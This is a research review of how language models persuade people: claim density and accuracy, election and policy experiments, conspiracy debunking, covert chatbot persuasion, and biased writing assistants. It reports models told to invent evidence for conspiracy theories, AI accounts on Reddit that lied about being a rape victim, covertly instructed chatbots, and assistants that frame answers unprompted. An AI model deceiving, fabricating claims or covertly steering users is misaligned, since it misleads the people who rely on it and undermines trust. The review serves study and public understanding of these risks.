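Fact-checking in the *Science* study rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by five points but did not clearly make models more persuasive.

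Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that an AI combining the most effective methods would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation. Nearly seven of those (30 percent) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, and it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the research, and its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, offers a simpler explanation for the false claims: a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

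Listeners did little to reward accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent of the variation between conditions, compared with 89 percent for all claims. That gap is weak evidence on its own, because there are only 13 conditions and a persuader who makes more claims usually makes more accurate ones too. The listeners' ratings are stronger evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up", their answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were actually inaccurate (r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

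The participants were members of the public talking about British policy, and a specialist should catch more errors in her own field. But 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes is roughly one every 23 seconds. At two minutes per claim, she would need 74 minutes to check them all, which the desk officer with a noon deadline doesn't have.

### Elections and campaign advertisements

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The conversations shifted preferences by about 3 points on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other. Among 501 people in Massachusetts, a conversation about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics shifted support by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. Most voters had probably thought much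 less about psychedelics than about Trump. The researchers also found effects in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

*AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that a model's persuasive effect fell by more than half when researchers barred it from using facts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's behaviour themselves. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) objects that forbidding a model to use facts may make its answers worse in other ways, so the loss may not be due to the missing facts alone.

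Lin and colleagues also rated the conversations on 27 persuasion strategies and linked politeness and evidence to larger shifts. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed the paper, pointed out that the researchers had instructed the model to be polite and fact-based. Its style is therefore little evidence of how a model would argue without those instructions.

Chen and colleagues' own results complicate the case for facts. They tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. Conversations with the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Conversations raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The 5.9 is an adjusted figure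 from an earlier study, because the video failed to load in that part of the experiment. These figures count people who changed sides, so they aren't comparable with points on an attitude scale. The models could also say far more than the videos, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The median conversation in August contained 614 words from the model.

Claude models were the most persuasive on average in both rounds, and Grok was generally the least. Chen and colleagues gave half of the conversations the same instruction to use facts that had worked best in the *Science* study, and this time it had no overall advantage:

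| Model, November 2025 | Plain instruction (percentage points) | Instruction to use facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The loss for OpenAI's models is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with this instruction in August.

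Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 conversations on ten strategies. Prominent use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people's views changed. The best predictor was a call to action, such as suggesting that the listener sign a petition, which GPT-5 used heavily when given the plain instruction. But the persuasion could have come first, since a model may propose a petition only once the listener agrees. Rating the prominence of sources also differs from counting claims, so the two sets of findings can both be right. Still, telling a model to use facts evidently doesn't make every model more persuasive, and nobody has yet shown why GPT-5 responded so differently from Claude.

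### Listeners who don't argue back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on how people respond to arguments when they believe they are talking with an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with a person and others with an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view.

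Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see no chance of changing a machine's, so they don't bother to argue and don't come up with reasons to defend their own view. He and his co-author tested this. The AI's advantage shrank when they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and also when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer, which may explain why labelling a written message as AI-generated seems to make so little difference.

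This mechanism probably explains little of the AI's lead over debaters and canvassers, because nobody told those listeners whether they were talking to an AI. It could matter more for officials, who know when they are using an AI adviser. An analyst who would dispute a colleague's draft may read a model's draft without objecting. But arguing with a model has its own risks. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees in which the more the consultants challenged a model's original answer, the harder it defended that answer. If claim density makes a model more persuasive, each challenge may add to the effect by prompting more claims.

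Giving people a reason to distrust a model can also make them argue with it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model's training data was slanted against their party. The strongest warning also included true details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other side.

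Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (confidence interval 16 to 40). Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion more than a general notice that AI systems can be biased. Warned participants stayed in the conversation, and those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. This fits Tomaino's account, but the experiment can't show that arguing protected them.

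Even the strongest warning removed less than half of the persuasive effect, and that reduction did not improve people's judgment. GPT-4.1 was arguing for the consensus among economists and had been instructed not to deceive, so the people who resisted it most kept more of their original error.

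## Can a conversation with an AI undo, or create, a false belief?

Few people care deeply about the economic misconceptions that GPT-4.1 corrected. Conspiracy theories, which attribute events to secret plots by powerful people, are a harder test. For years the leading psychological accounts held that people adopt them to feel in control, certain, safe or special, or to stay loyal to a group. If so, believers have a motive to ignore evidence against the theories, and better evidence should make little difference.

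In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't answer what believers actually thought. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them, and two people may believe the same theory on different evidence. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later asked believers to support the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, and found that 60 percent of the claims came from only one person each. A language model can reply to whichever claim a believer raises, whereas no leaflet could answer them all.

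### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this on 2,190 Americans in two main experiments. Participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers dropped anyone who gave a rating below 50.

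They then randomly assigned 60 percent of the participants to a conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory. The model received each person's rating and reasons, so its first message could address their evidence. The other 40 percent talked with it about American health care, firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. The conversations had three rounds and averaged 8.4 minutes. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, and afterwards they rated the same sentence again.

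In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Most methods achieve less. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports a meta-analysis in which the better interventions produced modest reductions.

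The figure of about 20 percent is a percentage of people's initial belief. In the first experiment, the treatment group lost 21.4 percent of its initial belief and the control group lost 1.0 percent. If the gap of 20.4 percent equals 16.8 points, the average starting level was 16.8/0.204, or about 82. The treatment group's average therefore fell from about 82 to about 65, still on the believing side of the scale. About 27 percent of the treatment group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

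Both groups had written out their reasons before their first rating, and the control group's beliefs barely changed afterward, so writing out reasons is unlikely to explain the effect. In the first experiment, the researchers found no significant rebound after ten days or two months. About 14 percent of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

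A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief did not clearly fall among the few participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments. These participants were only about 1 percent of the sample, too few to show that the model would generally not weaken true beliefs.

### The expression of concern and the replications

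In June 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the study it had published, a notice that alerts readers to a problem while the journal evaluates it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned that others found some of the reported values hard to reproduce. They investigated and told the journal about two faults. The manuscript and the published analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and an error in merging code had spliced extraneous rows into the public dataset. The researchers gave *Science* a corrected analysis that starts from the raw data, and they report that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* had announced no conclusion by early December 2026.

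The study's screening rules determined who counted as a believer. The first experiment excluded 157 people who had not given a genuine conspiracy theory, 56 who did not believe theirs and 55 whose theory the AI had summarised wrongly. Different rules would change the sample and its average starting belief, so the exact figures above are provisional.

Separate data that the faults can't have affected also support the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article gives no effect sizes, but these are the only replications cited here from outside the original team and its collaborators.

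Rabb and colleagues, who include all three of the original researchers, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. They used a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Discussing the theory with the model reduced belief by 13.1 points, or 16 percent of the starting level, relative to a control group that discussed working from home. A third group read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, and the conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this label did. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers should have responded to the label too. About half of the conversation's effect remained a month later, so it was less durable than the effect in the 2024 study.

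These averages include people who moved the other way. The original team also runs a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone can have a similar conversation. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that 61 percent of the visitors who finished became less certain of their theory, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain. The site has no control group, its users are mostly highly educated Democrats, and some of them were probably teasing the bot.

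### Firm beliefs and scarce facts

People with firm beliefs changed more than the older theories would predict. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found a smaller effect among participants who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, but belief still fell by 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). Rabb and colleagues also found a weaker effect among the quarter of their participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall. By contrast, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that among 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, those who believed the claims most strongly changed most. This may be partly because someone who starts at 95 points has further to fall than someone who starts at 55.

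Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human seems to matter little. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 955 people that the conversations also reduced belief among participants who took the AI for a human. *Just the facts* (2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to facts and evidence, which fits the earlier findings on claim density.

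*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking with a model reduces conspiracy beliefs in the first days of a crisis, when facts are scarce and officials most need to judge well. The experiments ran within days of two shootings in the United States, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants held conspiratorial views about the event, and there were 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second. In the first, talking with a model reduced belief by 7.0 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by 5.6 points more than reading a list of the known facts. In the second, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points.

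These effects are roughly half the size of those for older theories, but they occurred when almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump. The model relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It more often urged caution while the facts were unclear, pointed to reliable sources and asked the participant questions. This was sound advice, but the result also means that a model can shift opinion about a new event when it has little information to offer. A model whose instructions allow it to make up facts isn't limited by how little is known.

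### Arguing for the conspiracy

In all of these experiments the model argued for what the evidence supported. If its success depended on being right, the same model should do worse when it argues for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true.

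In the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards, and their instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, but the difference in size could be due to chance. The experiment had no control group, though people in similar earlier experiments hardly changed their beliefs after an unrelated chat.

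The second experiment used the standard version of GPT-4o, and its safeguards made almost no difference. The third added an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The fourth compared four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims, as a share of those supporting its assigned side | Average change in belief (points) |
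|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini were also more persuasive than GPT-4o when they argued against the theories, reducing belief by 17 to 25 points. They wrote about twice as much as GPT-4o, which may partly explain this. Of the three, Claude had the largest effect and the smallest share of false claims, so a larger share of false claims did not go with greater persuasiveness among them.

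Arguing for the truth produced large changes of mind more often than arguing against it. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The misleading conversations more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it. That may be enough to affect an official's decision, because a minister can order an evacuation over an attack she thinks is merely possible.

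A user's satisfaction with an AI adviser is poor evidence that the adviser is accurate. In the first experiment, people rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model that argued against the theory. They also found the misleading model more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI technologies rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading ones and 0.37 after the others. This difference was small, and it was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the misleading model better because it supported a suspicion they already partly held.

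### Corrections and accuracy instructions

The effect of the misleading conversations was reversible. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o with the full transcript rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But these participants were corrected within minutes by researchers who knew what the model had told them and why. An official who has absorbed a false claim from an AI adviser may never learn that it was false.

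The accuracy instruction works earlier, before the user has read anything false. It cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the model remained about as effective at arguing against conspiracies (11.0 points). In about 15 percent of the conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, and often presented accurate facts and argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it had 64 percent of the standard model's effect. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately and call its results exploratory, but the reduction is too large to attribute to chance.

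The remaining 4.6 points are harder to prevent. Belief in the conspiracy rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing ones that look suspicious and leaving out their context (sometimes called paltering). A reply that left out last year's field hospitals would mislead the desk officer in this way, and checking each of its claims would not reveal the omission.

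GPT-5.2's instructions allowed it to make things up, but it behaved much as if it had received the accuracy instruction. It refused outright in about 16 percent of the conversations and argued against the theory in 62 percent, so people the researchers meant to mislead ended up better informed. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. But the other three models complied with the same request, so a government can't assume that the model it has bought will refuse.

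In all of these misleading conversations, somebody had told the model to mislead. Chatbots do better in ordinary use. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The risk to an official therefore depends heavily on who writes her AI adviser's instructions, which she usually can't see.

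### What an official can rely on

An official can't reliably count on her own convictions to protect her, or on a false argument to sound false. Believers partly gave up theories they had held firmly, and uncertain people moved about as far toward falsehoods as away from them. The consent form in the 2026 experiments warned that the information might be inaccurate, but this didn't protect them either. Most national security practitioners also say that current models can be inaccurate, and that general knowledge may protect them just as little.

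The two results come from different groups of people. The firm beliefs that weakened were mostly false, and the model argued against them with mostly accurate evidence. The people who came to believe falsehoods had been unsure beforehand. None of these experiments tested whether a model can use false arguments to talk someone out of a firm belief that is true, such as an analyst's well-founded view of a country she has studied for 20 years. She may well resist better than the participants did. But governments ask for assessments mainly when the answer is uncertain, and a careful analyst should then be somewhere in the middle of the scale. The desk officer began at 20 percent, just outside the range from which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited, and moved to 45 percent after two replies.

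An official might be more careful about what she writes than about what she believes. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though private belief rose by more than 20 points on the belief scale. People may hesitate to put their name to a claim that could embarrass them. The official's name is on her memo too, but few people read it, and they may know less about the subject than she does.

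Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted who would be persuaded. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. The researchers also estimated how far apart the two opposing models would leave each person's belief. This gap ranged from 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants to 39.1 in the most persuadable. More education was associated with slightly more resistance, reducing the gap by only 1.6 points.

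## Do the effects last, and do they appear outside experiments?

For most of the effects described so far, researchers paid people to have a conversation and questioned them minutes later. The effects might vanish within weeks, and people might never have such a conversation outside an experiment.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the listeners from their contests between AI and human persuaders. Of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed British policy, 2,782 rated the same positions again, a median of ten months after the conversation.

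At the follow-up, which the researchers hadn't preregistered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), too small to distinguish from zero. That leaves 14 percent of the AI's effect and 5 percent of the humans', but the human share could be anywhere from nothing to a quarter, so the difference doesn't show that AI persuasion lasts better.

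The small effect that remained ten months later is still informative, because any listeners who had changed their first answers only to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep that up. The follow-up also showed no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though there was reason to expect it would. Attitudes that people change without much thought tend not to last, and the AI's long, quick messages may have left listeners little time to think of objections.

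The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. When the researchers gave listeners a new £1 and asked again how much they would give to Save the Children, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on the decision.

The effects on conspiracy beliefs seemed to last longer than those on policy views, but researchers followed them for at most two months. No one surveyed the British participants again that soon, so the two effects may fade at similar rates. If the AI's effect on policy views shrank at a steady rate, it lost less than one percent a day and halved about every three and a half months. It may instead have lost much of its strength in the first week.

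For a decision made the same day, the effect measured straight after the conversation is a better guide than the effect measured months later. The desk officer in the foreign ministry finishes her memo half an hour after she last argues with the model, so any later change in her views comes too late to affect it. Similarly, listeners were no more generous months later, but the charity had already received the extra donations from the first round, and an evacuation would be even harder to reverse than a donation.

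Any one conversation should have less effect on a standing view, such as a ministry's general opinion of how aggressive a neighbour is, because officials form such views over years and have many chances to revise them. Even so, if the officer's phrase "offensive preparations" goes into the files, a colleague may read it long after the officer has gone back to her original opinion.

Advice can also change what people do without changing much of what they understand. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty about inflation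 and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. A follow-up survey that measured only beliefs could therefore miss an effect on decisions.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Studies in which people agree to be persuaded can't show what happens when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. He had already found large effects as a co-author of the comparison of seven models, in which conversations changed more minds than campaign videos did.

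He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered eight-week experiment. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction. The third used the same version as the second, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

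Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, those shifts would be 0.85 points and 9 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, they were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The larger figure is close to those from the earlier survey experiments, so the participants were evidently not unusually hard to persuade. The true effect behind the smaller figure could easily be zero, because with three groups of equal size, chance could move such an estimate by nearly 0.09 in either direction, or by less if the analysis adjusted for people's first answers. But a true effect near 0.36 is very unlikely.

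The covert effect was a little under a tenth of the open one. The chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, so the explanation depends on how often that happened. If roughly one user in ten had a single conversation of comparable strength, covert argument could work as well as open argument once it starts. If the topic came up much more often than that, covert argument must be weak, perhaps because a chatbot that hides its purpose can't keep arguing for 14 minutes. The overall averages fit either explanation.

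Kalla thinks the survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This seems right for voters, most of whom have little reason to ask a chatbot repeatedly about one economic policy. Timing may also have widened the gap, since some of the covert arguments presumably came weeks before the final questions and their effects had time to fade.

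### Getting anyone to listen

Several sceptics had made much the same argument before Kalla's results appeared. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is harder. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news however widely they use AI, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies have forced participants to be exposed to the AI, without asking whether they would consider such outreach legitimate.

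Tadepalli looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7 percent of the people it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people targeted.

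He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The evidence about texting is the most useful part of this case because it concerns the same kind of conversation that the experiments tested. It shows that people rarely listened to the chatbots. It doesn't show that the chatbots failed to persuade those who did, though so few people could hardly have moved the polls. The advertising figures are weaker evidence because an advertisement made with AI can't answer objections as a chatbot can, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. So many things affect elections that a late swing toward the Democrats is little evidence of the effect of any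 one of them.

Campaigns have also only just begun to use the method. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns experimenting with AI agents that can each hold thousands of text conversations a day. One of these campaigns was that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". Poor results from a first attempt may be due more to the campaigns' inexperience than to the models' limits.

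Linch, reviewing the evidence for the research organisation Forethought, gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments. He puts current AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. His definition of persuasion is broad, so a model that wins every argument but can't start one scores poorly. Under the narrower definition used here, the lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about ability, because the models may only have lacked an audience.

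He also reports the best counterexample. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Linch says the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds. An earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors rated written arguments, had put GPT-4o at about the 78th. The accounts told lies that few laboratories would permit, such as claiming to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash. It suggests that experiments may understate how persuasive a model can be when its instructions allow such deception. But the people on the forum had asked for arguments, so the study isn't evidence against the point about attention.

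The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part. But they add that hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so campaigns wouldn't have to recruit an audience. Kalla tested something close to this in an experiment on one policy and found very little effect.

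### What a changed vote costs

The cost of getting people's attention also explains why AI persuasion is cheaper than campaigning, but not dramatically so. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and four colleagues, estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Simon notes that the chatbot estimate includes the price of reaching people. In principle, the cost per changed mind is the cost of getting one person into a conversation divided by the share of conversations that change a mind. If each conversation costs $6 to arrange and one in ten succeeds, each changed mind costs $60, even if the model costs almost nothing to run.

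Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes the experiments behind the estimate. The first had 5,150 participants and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy. Both changed attitudes, and the researchers found no difference between their effects immediately afterwards or five weeks later. Whether the chatbot posed as a human or identified itself as an AI also made no difference. A second experiment covered three issues and found either no consistent difference or a slight advantage for humans. The researchers then simulated the costs and concluded that traditional methods still scale better because so few people engage with political chatbots.

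These estimates come from older models. In the later tests by Chen and colleagues, newer models changed about 50% more minds than an immigration video did. If reaching a voter still cost the same, an improvement of that size would cut the cost per changed mind by about a third, but it would not increase the number of people willing to talk.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

A model may influence people without any campaign or hidden instruction behind it. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined how models answer ordinary requests for information and advice. The researchers took 40 questions from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A model also played the user, in 15 styles ranging from asking for facts to arguing. The researchers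 told the answering model to be persuasive in one condition and gave it minimal instructions in the other.

The models used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies without being told to persuade. People used at least one in 63.4 percent of 372 popular comments on the same questions.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9 percent of the models' replies and 22.6 percent of the human ones. Helpful answers to political questions usually give reasons, so the count will include a great deal of plain explanation. The researchers say that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive, and they did not measure whether the messages changed anyone's views.

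Framing, or presenting information from an angle that favours one reading of it, is more troubling. It appeared in about a third of the models' replies and about 5 percent of the human comments. When told to persuade, the models used framing more, and the share of replies that prompted users to reflect for themselves fell from about 21 percent to under 4 percent. The simulated users' style made little difference to the overall mix of techniques, so a user who argues may get much the same mix as one who simply asks.

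An official's everyday questions are closer to these than to a debate on British policy. The audit gives a reason to expect an AI adviser to frame its answers even when nobody wants it to, but it can't show how much the framing matters.

### An official who has to ask

Nobody has run a study like Kalla's inside a ministry, so what follows is inference from experiments on the public.

The problem of attention largely disappears when the desk officer uses a model. A campaign's chatbot has to interrupt people who would rather be left alone, but she opens the model herself, types in the question she has to decide, and reads the answer closely because her memo depends on it. Her conversation begins with the subject at hand, whereas Kalla's chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up.

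Whether his result should reassure her depends on why the covert effect was so small. If the topic seldom arose, the experiment is weak evidence about someone who raises it every day. If covert argument did little even when the topic arose, she is probably safer than the open experiments suggest. It would help to compare how much views changed among users who brought up the policy often and those who rarely did, though the two groups would differ in other ways too.

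Cost and scale are also smaller obstacles to influencing a government decision than to winning votes. A campaign needs thousands of votes, and at $48 or more per vote it has to find both the money and people who will listen. A state decision may depend on one minister and the few people who write for her, and their employer has already paid for the language model they use. Someone who managed to alter the model's instructions would not need to recruit an audience.

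The effect of a single conversation on her general view of the neighbour should mostly fade within a year, but she will consult the model again tomorrow. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or compound it. The effects can't simply add up, since eight conversations at 12.9 points each would exceed the whole scale. But her view could stay shifted if each conversation just replaced what had faded since the last. Daily use might also make her more sceptical or more trusting, depending on how often the model turns out to be right.

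Other limits probably do apply to an analyst. Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for these experiments don't hold their views very strongly, and she may hold much firmer views on her own subject. An analyst can also check the model's answer against cables, colleagues and her own memory, while the participants had little besides the chat.

Most of the time, nobody will have told the official's AI adviser to argue for anything. If its mistakes favor different sides, they should partly cancel out over a year of memos, although one wrong answer on the morning of a crisis could still do damage. Mistakes that all favor the same side would not cancel out, and every official who used the same model would get answers with that bias.

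## Can a writing assistant change what its user thinks?

A model can pass a bias to its user without arguing for it. A writing assistant only proposes the next words, and the user accepts, edits or ignores them. The desk officer in the foreign ministry took the phrase "offensive preparations" from a draft that contained no reason for preferring it. Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot had almost no effect on its users, but suggested wording may work differently.

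### Five sentences about social media

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About a second and a half after they stopped typing, it showed a suggestion they could accept word by word. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the model generate arguments that social media is good for society for one group, and arguments that it is bad for society for the other.

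A separate panel of 500 people then judged the sentences. The control group argued in 28 percent of its sentences that social media was good and in 38 percent that it was bad. Compared with the control group, participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad.

In a survey after the task, 45 percent of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Each assistant shifted what people wrote by about half a standard deviation and their attitudes by about a fifth of one, so less than half of the change in their writing carried over into what they said they believed.

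Few participants noticed the bias. Ten percent of those whose own view matched the assistant's said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced, and only about a fifth thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

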